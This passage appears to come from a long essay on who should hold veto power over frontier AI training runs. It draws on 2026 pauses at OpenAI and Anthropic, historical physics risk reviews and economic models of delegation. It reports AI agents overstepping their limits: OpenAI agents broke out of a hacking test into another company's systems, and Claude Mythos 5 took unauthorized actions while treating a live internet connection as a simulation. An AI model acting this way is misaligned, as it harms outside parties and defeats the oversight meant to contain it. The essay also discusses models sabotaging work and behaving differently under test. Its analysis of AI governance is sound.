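OpenAI cited "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It moved staff to security and alignment. It also estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Outside experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Nobody outside the company has estimated the cost of the lost training time.

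The large run was still on hold on August 26. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted on August 28, once the new safety and security requirements were in place. In the same announcement, on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after it had first raised the possibility.

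### Who made the decisions

OpenAI has not named the people who ordered the two-week pause, held back the large run or allowed it to resume. In its announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1, the company wrote "we" throughout. Under its framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, so Altman presumably approved all three decisions.

The Safety Advisory Group's role is almost as unclear. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the investigation and repairs had gone through its usual safety governance. It mentioned both the group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, but did not say there what either body had recommended. The report therefore doesn't show whether the group proposed the pause or thought two weeks was enough.

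In an earlier Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Confidentiality may help members speak freely, but it also means that outsiders can't know whether, or how often, the committee has blocked a launch.

OpenAI's promise of clearer rules for stopping and restarting runs suggests that its staff did not know in June who could make those decisions.

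OpenAI has also made some checks compulsory. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new alignment test that can block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more employees get access. This gives testers more power than they had with GPT-4o, because the model has to pass before employees can work with it. However, the test comes after at least some of the training, so it does not help someone who objects to starting the run.

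### Anthropic's pause and its delay

Anthropic seemed to be taking the opposite course. On August 14 it argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. But about two weeks later Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on September 2 that Anthropic had halted the training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a hacking test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had continued to operate on the assumption that it was in a simulation, even after encountering evidence that it was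 connected to the live internet.

The August argument may be consistent with the pause, since a company can think its released models are safe and still want to fix how it trains the next ones. But outsiders following the debate in August did not know both facts. Nolan also does not say who ordered the pause, or whether the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it or only agreed to it. Anthropic promised an outside review by METR. It also said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, before either incident.

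The delay announced on November 30 is the best evidence that a company can act early. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had raised its standard for alignment and security, and that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he would postpone the run further if necessary.

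Readers of the LessWrong forum asked how anyone could check this. One commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and be moving to later stages of training anyway, which would make the delay a small sacrifice. Another replied that an employee would be tempted to expose such a public claim if it were false. Neither had inside knowledge. The first commenter's suspicion is hard to dismiss because Anthropic has not published its original schedule. However, the company did make a visible sacrifice when it moved researchers from capability work to safety.

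The benefit of the six-week delay is also smaller than its length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models the pace of AI research, estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland adds that the model probably understates the effect slightly. Anthropic has delayed one pretraining run but not its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods and use what they learn in a run that starts in January.

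Lifland's group expects more from another part of the announcement, Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. The group estimates that keeping this up throughout AI's takeover of AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty and measure only lost speed, not gains in security or alignment. Six weeks of good security work could be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they otherwise would.

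### Can executives be trusted with the decision?

There is a respectable case that the companies can restrain themselves. No regulator is known to have ordered any of these pauses. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer, when a late model could have lost them customers and lowered their share price. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of a possible danger, and Anthropic delayed its November run without waiting for an accident. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. Her opinion deserves some weight because she has little reason to flatter him. Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but he has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

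The timing of the summer pauses supports a less generous view. OpenAI halted training after its agents had broken into another company, about two months after its staff had first seen them on the internet. Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but asked the companies to act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events" next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

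The executives were also under pressure from their own staff. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way of slowing frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories. Several of OpenAI's senior safety people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, capability researchers and safety specialists already have some unwritten power over training, since a lab cannot train a frontier model without them. Resigning is a clumsy way to use that power, because people who leave can no longer see what happens in the next run.

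Anthropic's November delay is the main evidence against the view that executives act only after an incident. It followed a summer of incidents, including Anthropic's own, so it was early only relative to the next one. Still, a careful manager should learn from one accident before another happens. The larger problem is that companies choose which decisions to reveal. If a chief executive had approved a run in October over a safety team's objections, the public would probably not know.

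As far as outsiders can tell, executives ordered or agreed to all of the 2026 pauses, and no safety specialist is known to have said no to an executive who wanted to go ahead. The executives were willing to give up several weeks when the danger was plain to them. It is still unknown how they would respond if a subordinate with ambiguous test results asked for six months, which is the situation a veto is meant for. The test of GPT-4 in India comes closer to that situation, and Microsoft went ahead with it without the approval.

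Giving the veto to someone else would not have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face break-in either. On June 27 the people who had found the message board were asked, in effect, whether to stop, and they advised against stopping. A safety specialist with a veto would have had to learn of the alert that day and interpret it differently.

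## Do the people who build a dangerous technology judge its danger best?

The argument for giving capability experts the veto starts from the claim that danger depends on technical details, such as what the training rewards and which tools the model can reach. The people who build the system know those details best, so they should notice a danger first. They should also stop fewer safe runs, because they can tell a real threat from one that only sounds frightening.

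OpenAI's agents got onto the internet over the summer through something as obscure as a store of software packages, which supports the claim about detail. The claim about builders' knowledge needs a qualification for AI. An engineer who designs a bomb chooses every part of it, whereas AI developers choose the data and the rewards and then have to test the model to find out what it has learned, so they know the training process better than the model it produces.

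History can help answer whether builders also judge danger better. Several times, physicists have had to assess before an experiment whether their own work might cause a catastrophe.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and the explosion might heat it enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview that Teller had given the calculation to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

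Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the analysis in a 1946 report, LA-602, a year after the first test. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would release energy with the rate at which hot electrons would radiate energy away through air too transparent to trap it. The fire could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they assumed the most dangerous case, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. They allowed a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and asked for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

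This case supports trusting the builders' judgment. One of them saw the danger, and others worked out the right answer. Nobody outside could have done the same, because the question was secret.

They had more trouble deciding how much danger to accept. Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview published in 1959 that he would have refused to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. He said calculations had put it slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003), a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, found no basis for such a figure in LA-602. He asked Bethe about it through an intermediary, and Bethe thought Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. If Buck reported him correctly, Compton misremembered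 the analysis and relied on a personal limit for the risk of global catastrophe, which his knowledge of nuclear physics did not qualify him to set for everyone else.

### The bomb that was twice as powerful as planned

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. Scientists had predicted that the test, Castle Bravo, would yield 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but it yielded 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers knew the bomb better than anyone else, and its yield was one of the things they most wanted to predict correctly.

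The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction in the bomb's fuel, which contained both lithium-6 and lithium-7. They supposedly ignored what lithium-7 would add to the yield. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives this as a textbook case of experts who understood the theory but used too narrow a model.

*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) shows that the explanation is false. Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, simulated the explosion with modern software and found that lithium-7 added little to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, got similar results with their own software. Physicists did know little about lithium-7 at the time. One of the first published measurements of the relevant reactions appeared on the day of the test, and by July the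 estimated rate at which lithium-7 produces tritium, a fusion fuel, had risen more than sixfold. But the fault may lie in how the early calculations treated materials under extreme heat and pressure. Bates and Chadwick concede that the real reason may never be fully understood.

Castle Bravo therefore counts against the builders twice. They got the yield wrong by a factor of more than two, and the mistaken explanation then circulated inside their own laboratory as well as in popular histories. But correcting that explanation took weapons scientists with access to the laboratories' software.

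### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Physicists at the Brookhaven laboratory near New York built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to collide gold nuclei at almost the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it began running, readers of Scientific American wrote to ask whether it could create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that it could not, but added a danger the readers had not mentioned, that the collider might produce strangelets, tiny lumps of a hypothetical material called strange matter. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible".

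The exchange fits the argument for competence well, since the outsiders worried about the wrong thing and an expert raised a more credible concern. But Johnson (2016) notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that later work in string theory undermined Wilczek's reasons for dismissing black holes.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found that a disaster required four conditions. Strange matter had to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it had to last long enough to be dangerous, the collisions had to be able to make them, and the lumps had to carry a negative charge, since ordinary nuclei would repel positive ones. According to theory, each condition was unlikely. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have also caused similar collisions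 on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

Three physicists connected with CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, made a similar argument based on exploding stars. If such collisions in space made dangerous strangelets, stars would absorb them and explode more often than astronomers observe. The physicists put the risk from running RHIC for ten years at no more than 2 in 100 million.

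Kent did not dispute the theoretical arguments, which he said were generally regarded as convincing. He objected to how the physicists had used the evidence from the Moon and the stars. The first version of the Brookhaven review described one result as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although it allowed a risk of up to one in 10,000 of destroying the Earth. The true risk could have been zero, but the upper limit was reassuring by itself only if a risk that high was acceptable.

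Kent later guessed how four able physicists had come to make this mistake. If the collider were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, then on the review's most cautious assumptions, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 of them on the Moon and destroyed it. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster. But if the collider's chance of making one were only one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one on the Moon on average, with about a 37% chance of making none. The Moon's survival is therefore little evidence against a risk of that size.

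Kent also converted the limits into expected deaths. A chance of 2 in 100 million, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, gives 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Scaled to an accident that would kill everyone on Earth, that standard would require a yearly risk below about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. The leader of the CERN team called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

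### How the physicists replied

The Brookhaven physicists revised their review after Kent's criticisms. They removed the reassuring descriptions of the limits and wrote that they were not attempting a risk analysis or deciding what risk was acceptable. They now stressed that their case rested on basic physics, with the Moon as additional support. They also pointed out that someone willing to assume arbitrarily strange physics can defeat any limit, and that the assumptions needed to defeat the lunar argument would not make dangerous strangelets more likely.

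This reply is strong on the physics, but it came late for the decision. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still referred readers to the first version.

Both arguments from nature had gaps, and people outside each team found them. The CERN physicists showed that the lunar argument would fail if strangelets came only from collisions between gold nuclei and were produced at rest. In their revised review, Jaffe and colleagues reported others' finding that the CERN team's argument from stars would fail if strangelets lasted long enough to do harm on Earth but decayed before a star could absorb them.

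The question arose again with CERN's own Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) updated an earlier safety report in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* at the request of CERN's management, and four of the five worked in CERN's theory division. They calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. But anything a cosmic ray creates tends to keep moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while a collider's products could be slow enough to stay. The team therefore also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. Dangerous black holes would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers still observe such stars. The team concluded that there was no basis for concern.

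### The chance that the argument is wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> for a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. Ord and colleagues explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, but people need to know the probability of disaster, full stop. Call the disaster X and the soundness of the argument A. Then

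P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

The first half is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second half is the same calculation for the case where the argument is unsound, marked by ¬.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Readers think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument contains a serious mistake, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The chance that the argument is mistaken and disaster occurs is then one in a million. Adding the roughly one in a billion chance that the argument is sound and disaster still occurs brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had given 10<sup>-40</sup> instead, the total would still be about one in a million, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

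Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals' papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. The CERN team's argument about exploding stars had around 30 steps. Even if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing, far more than the risk it was meant to rule out.

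In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, the cosmologist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because even if planets were often destroyed, people could only find themselves on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with evidence about when planets formed, and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. The collider was apparently safe, but the experts had missed this flaw in their reasoning for years.

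The hardest part of the formula to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument fails. The physicists could object that a flawed safety argument does not make strangelets dangerous, just as a flawed proof that a pencil is harmless does not make pencils dangerous. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, while physicists had described at least one way a collider might. They admit that nobody knows what value to use and that their numbers are only illustrations. They praise the physicists' work on black holes at the LHC for using three separate arguments, each of which would still hold if the one before it failed, but they wanted people from outside theoretical physics to help judge the remaining risk.

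Neither collider has caused a disaster, but that does not show whether the reviewers or their critics reasoned better, because the critics did not expect one either. Francesco Calogero, a physicist who accused the reviewers of caring too much about public relations, also thought the probability of disaster was tiny.

The critics also made mistakes. For years, Kent's paper gave one of the Brookhaven limits as one in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000. Johnson, a law professor, found the error when he tried to work out the figure himself. Ord and colleagues repeated the false story about lithium-7 in a paper about hidden errors in expert arguments.

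### Who has predicted AI best?

These episodes are few and unusual. AI forecasts provide more evidence, because many people have made predictions that others can now check.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 participants (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). About half were experts in relevant fields. The others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events but often no special knowledge of the subject. Participants were asked about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The experts did better, but both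 groups had considered it very unlikely.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying. In April and May 2026 the institute asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best model at the start of the survey could manage 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median answers of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' knowledge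 gave them no visible advantage on this question.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who assumed that the leaders' predictions for the next six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow.

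The people closest to the work have recently been the best at predicting how fast AI improves. This supports the argument for competence, with some reservations. Company leaders can see models that nobody else has seen, so they may have better information rather than better judgement. They also have reasons to predict rapid progress whatever the evidence. A group that always expects rapid progress will appear to have good judgement when progress is rapid, and we cannot tell from 18 months of a single trend whether its members would notice a slowdown.

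These forecasts all concern what AI can do, but someone deciding whether to veto a training run also has to predict what harm might follow. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that gave 8 experts and 10 superforecasters hypothetical results about AI's ability to do AI research and asked what would happen next. METR ran it because people disagreed substantially about what such results would mean for society. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a company can predict a capability without foreseeing the harm. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability because it expected them to be good at hacking, but its staff did not foresee that the models would break out of the test and into another company's systems.

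Forecasters may also be worst at predicting the abilities that matter most for safety. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of predictions for AI test scores in 2025. The median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The only large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This is only one test in one year, but a company relying on that forecast would have prepared for AI that was much worse at hacking.

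### Are capability and safety different skills?

The collider case suggests that understanding a technology and judging its danger are separate skills. The Brookhaven physicists knew as much about quarks as anyone, but they made mistakes about what a reassuring observation could prove and how small a risk had to be to be acceptable. Kent concluded that scientists without training in risk analysis cannot be relied on to interpret the risks of their own science. Some of these mistakes may have come from what the physicists stood to lose, but their misreading of what the Moon's survival proved looks like an ordinary error of reasoning, which anyone might make outside their own field.

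The same error is easy to make with AI. Suppose a team gives a model 10,000 test tasks and it never tries to sabotage its work. If the true rate of sabotage were one in 10,000, the model would still have a 37% chance of a clean record, as the Moon did. A company that then used the model for a billion tasks could expect 100,000 acts of sabotage. This assumes the model behaves the same in tests as at work, which it may not if it can tell them apart.

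Someone who has spent years raising models' scores knows which training changes are likely to produce a sudden jump in ability, and can often recognise a software fault at a glance. But that experience doesn't teach anyone how accidents develop. At OpenAI, the important facts were spread across several teams, and the people who dealt with each warning thought it was manageable. Capability experts are likely to miss dangers like this, where no single part looks alarming. They may also treat strange behaviour as a fault to fix before the next run, when it is a reason not to start that run.

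Safety specialists can misjudge danger for different reasons. Those who don't work on training may approve a dangerous run because they don't know that a new method has made last year's tests useless, or that a run that looks like the previous one will produce a much more capable model. They may also stop a harmless run because of a frightening result that a training engineer could easily have explained.

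Builders such as Teller and the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger found dangers that outsiders could not have found. People with different training also found faults that the builders had missed. The most useful of these critics, such as Kent and Tegmark, knew enough physics to follow the argument but had not written it. None of these cases compares the two groups' answers to the same question, so they can't show which group would make fewer mistakes about a training run.

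Ord and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of knowledge by having one team of experts assess the risk as well as it can while a second team tries to show that the danger is real. The two teams criticise each other's work over several rounds. For a training run, the research leads could explain why they expect it to be safe, and safety specialists could look for a faulty step in the argument. The specialists would need to see the training logs as well as the summary, because a mistake like the one about the Moon can be hidden in a sentence that every expert on the project has read and approved.

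## Is a well-informed judge with a stake better than a less informed one without?

Capability experts may understand a training run better than anyone else, but they tend to gain the most if it goes ahead. A safety specialist with less to gain may be worse at telling a dangerous run from a safe one. The better choice between them depends on how much worse the specialist's judgement is and how much the expert's interests bias the decision.

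Economists have studied this problem in ordinary firms, where the person who knows most about a project is often the one who wants it approved. Banks have tried to solve it by giving power to risk officers who do not trade.

### The point at which a run should stop

Suppose a run brings a benefit B if it goes ahead, and also a loss L if it turns out to cause harm. If the probability of harm is p, the expected value of going ahead is B − pL. Stopping is worth zero. The run should therefore stop when

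p > B / L

With a benefit of 10 and a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 1%. Both figures could be in millions of dollars, but that requires putting a dollar value on deaths.

Suppose a decision-maker enjoys the whole benefit B but bears only a fraction w of the loss L. They will stop only when the probability of harm p exceeds B/(wL), which is 1/w times the correct threshold of B/L. Someone who bears a fifth of the loss will accept up to a 5% chance of harm when the limit should be 1%, and may do so sincerely.

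A stake distorts a judge's decision when the judge's share of the benefit differs from their share of the loss. An employee who receives a tenth of the benefit and bears a tenth of the loss still vetoes at the right level of risk. But a research lead gets credit, and perhaps a bonus, for a successful run, while most of the harm from a stolen or escaped model would fall on strangers. Safety specialists can be biased the other way. If they would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful model, they will veto runs at too low a level of risk.

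### Five ways to decide on the same run

At an invented company, each training run has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, with the same benefit of 10 and loss of 1,000. The capability lead raises an alarm over 90% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones. The safety specialist is less accurate, and raises an alarm over 70% of dangerous runs and 20% of safe ones. In this example, their mistakes are unrelated, both act on what they find, and a stopped run does no harm and never restarts.

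Out of 10,000 runs, 50 are dangerous and the rest are safe. If the lead decides, she stops 45 of the dangerous runs and about 500 of the safe ones. The roughly 9,457 runs that go ahead bring a benefit of 10 each, but the five dangerous ones among them also cause a loss of 1,000 each. The net benefit, averaged over all 10,000 runs, is 8.96 per run. The table gives the same calculation for other arrangements and for two other sizes of loss.

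| Who can stop a run | Dangerous runs missed | Safe runs stopped | Value if the loss is 200 | Value if the loss is 1,000 | Value if the loss is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 0% | 9.00 | 5.00 | −40.00 |
| The lead | 10% | 5% | 9.36 | 8.96 | 4.46 |
| The specialist | 30% | 20% | 7.68 | 6.48 | −7.03 |
| Either of them | 3% | 24% | 7.53 | 7.41 | 6.06 |
| Only both together | 37% | 1% | 9.50 | 8.02 | −8.63 |

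At a loss of 1,000, an unbiased lead does best deciding alone. Giving the specialist a veto as well catches another seven in every 100 dangerous runs, but it also stops another 19 in every 100 safe ones, and safe runs are 199 times as common. Even a neutral judge who saw both results should side with the lead whenever the two disagreed, because the chance of harm is about 0.2% when only the specialist is alarmed, well under the threshold, and 3.3% when only the lead is.

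Of the runs over which the lead raises an alarm, 8.3% are dangerous, so the expected loss from going ahead is 83. A lead biased enough to count less than about 12% of that loss considers it smaller than the benefit of 10, and goes ahead. She never stops a run, so the value falls to 5.0, the same as if nobody had a veto. The less accurate specialist is then the better choice, at 6.48.

The company may not know which kind of lead it has. On these numbers, it should still choose the lead if it thinks she is more than 37% likely to act on her own alarms.

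The specialist has to be even more impartial than the lead because his evidence is weaker. He raises so many false alarms that only 1.7% of the runs that worry him are dangerous, and he would ignore his own alarm if he counted less than 58% of the loss. An overcautious specialist who counted less than about 19% of the benefit would stop every run, including those that raised no alarm. The value would then be zero, which is worse than having no veto.

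### When the loss or the error rates change

The best arrangement depends on how bad a disaster would be. If the loss from a disaster would be above about 5,400, the company does best to let either person veto a run, because missing a danger would then be worse than losing many runs. If the loss would be below about 305, it does best to stop a run only when both object. So two people who agree about how good the experts are could still disagree about who should hold the veto if one expects a much worse disaster.

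A larger loss also makes bias more harmful. The lead acts on her alarm only if she personally counts the loss as at least about 121, however much everyone else loses. That is only 1.2% of a total loss of 10,000, but her personal loss doesn't grow in proportion to the total, because an executive can lose a job, a reputation and some shares only once. If her personal loss can never reach 121, she will ignore her alarms however large the disaster, and at a total loss of 10,000 this bias lowers the value from 4.46 to −40.

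At a loss of 1,000, each extra percentage point of false alarms hurts the company about twice as much as an extra point of misses. If the specialist stopped only 5% of safe runs, his value would rise from 6.48 to 7.97, still below the unbiased lead's. If he stopped more than 35% of them, the company would do better with no veto at all. At a loss of 10,000, an extra point of misses hurts the company five times as much as an extra point of false alarms.

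The case for two vetoes depends heavily on the assumption that the two people make unrelated mistakes, because a second veto helps only when it catches something the first person would have missed. If the specialist uses the lead's tests, he may miss every danger that she misses while still raising his own false alarms. In that case, at a loss of 10,000, two vetoes are worth only 2.57, less than the 4.46 for the lead's veto alone.

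### Can the specialist decide on the lead's information?

One remedy is to let an unbiased specialist decide after hearing the lead's findings. In the example, that would recover the full 8.96 even if the lead was biased, as long as the lead reported her alarms honestly.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate proposes a project to a boss, and both try to learn what the possible projects are worth. A boss who succeeds picks the project she prefers. A boss who learns nothing keeps formal authority but accepts the subordinate's proposal, for fear of choosing something worse, which gives the subordinate real authority.

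Suppose a safety officer can judge only two runs in ten for herself, while the lead understands nine in ten. The lead then controls about seven decisions in ten, although the officer signs all of them. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give the subordinate even more control, including an overloaded boss, an urgent decision, and several bosses who must all agree before they can intervene. They give the example of outside examiners, who first see a thesis when it is finished and usually have to accept it. A safety officer who first hears of a run the day before it starts is in a similar position.

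However, the boss in this model gives in because the subordinate's favourite project is never bad for her, whereas a dangerous training run would be. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one project would do harm and the boss can check any evidence she receives. Even an ignorant boss can then use her authority by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate shows that his proposal is not the harmful one.

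The worked example leaves out an advantage of an approval right. If a run cannot start without the specialist's agreement, the lead has a reason to hand over evidence. Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" if the recipient can verify it and "soft" if they have to take it on trust. A checkpoint that the specialist can test is fairly hard information. The lead's hunch that a strange result is only a software fault is soft, and an approval right cannot make it verifiable.

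Supervision also gives a subordinate less reason to investigate if he expects the boss to overrule him, and he may withhold information that would help her do so. In the model, an expert whose aims differ sharply from the boss's shares more information when he makes the decision himself. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with misconduct that everyone already knows how to recognise, such as embezzlement, where closer checking improves behaviour. At an AI company, checking whether a team ran the required tests should make it more likely to run them, but a team that expects a refusal may not look for dangers nobody has thought of.

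### How an interested adviser shades a report

When the listener cannot verify the information, the adviser can say anything. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an adviser who wants a somewhat different decision from the listener cannot credibly give an exact figure and in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies.

In a simple version of their model, the danger of a run can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The specialist wants safeguards that match the danger, while the lead, who knows the danger, wants them 10 points lower. If the specialist believed her figures, she would report 10 points below the true danger. Once he learned to add 10, she would learn to subtract 20, and soon he could no longer infer the danger from her figures.

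The lead can still credibly report whether the danger is above or below 70. If she says "low", the specialist sets the safeguards at 35, the middle of the lower range, and if she says "high", he sets them at 85, the middle of the upper range. When the danger is exactly 70, the lead would like safeguards of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. She prefers 35 when the danger is below 70 and 85 when it is above, so she has no reason to lie.

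Crawford and Sobel found that advice can be more informative when the two people's aims are closer. If the lead wanted safeguards only 2 points lower, she could use five ranges instead of two. If she wanted them 25 or more points lower, nothing she said would help. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that an adviser with the same aims can reveal everything, while the advice of one with exactly opposite aims is worthless.

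Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded from this kind of model that it is better to let the informed person decide than to ask them for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the listener's uncertainty. In the example, a lead who decides alone always sets the safeguards 10 points too low, while a specialist who hears only "low" or "high" from the lead is typically off by about 18 points. The lead remains the better choice until their preferences differ by about 29 points.

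Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the informed person usually makes matters worse, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert who fears a veto shapes the proposal to avoid one, so the proposal reveals less of what the expert knows. This is the best theoretical argument for leaving the decision with a mildly biased expert.

The argument is weaker for a go/no-go decision, because safeguards can be set at many levels but a run either starts or does not. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) modelled a yes-or-no decision with a neutral decision-maker and an expert who leans towards yes. They found that a decision-maker with no information of her own never gains by handing the decision to the expert. If the expert's bias is small, she follows the advice, and the result is the same as if the expert had decided. If the bias is too large for the advice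 to be useful, she does better to keep the decision.

Their model also shows when the decision-maker should believe the lead. If the decision-maker would let a run proceed without advice, as she should in the worked example at a loss of 1,000, she should always believe a lead who tells her to stop, because that advice goes against the lead's own interest. At a loss of 10,000, the decision-maker refuses by default, and the lead has to persuade her to approve the run. A heavily biased lead cannot, so even safe runs stay blocked. Such a lead would gain by credibly giving up some of her stake, because the decision-maker would then believe her when she said a run was safe.

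### How many people should have to agree?

A company could also ask more people to approve each run. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, in which any one of several people can approve it. Because everyone sometimes misjudges projects, adding a level of approval blocks more bad projects but also more good ones.

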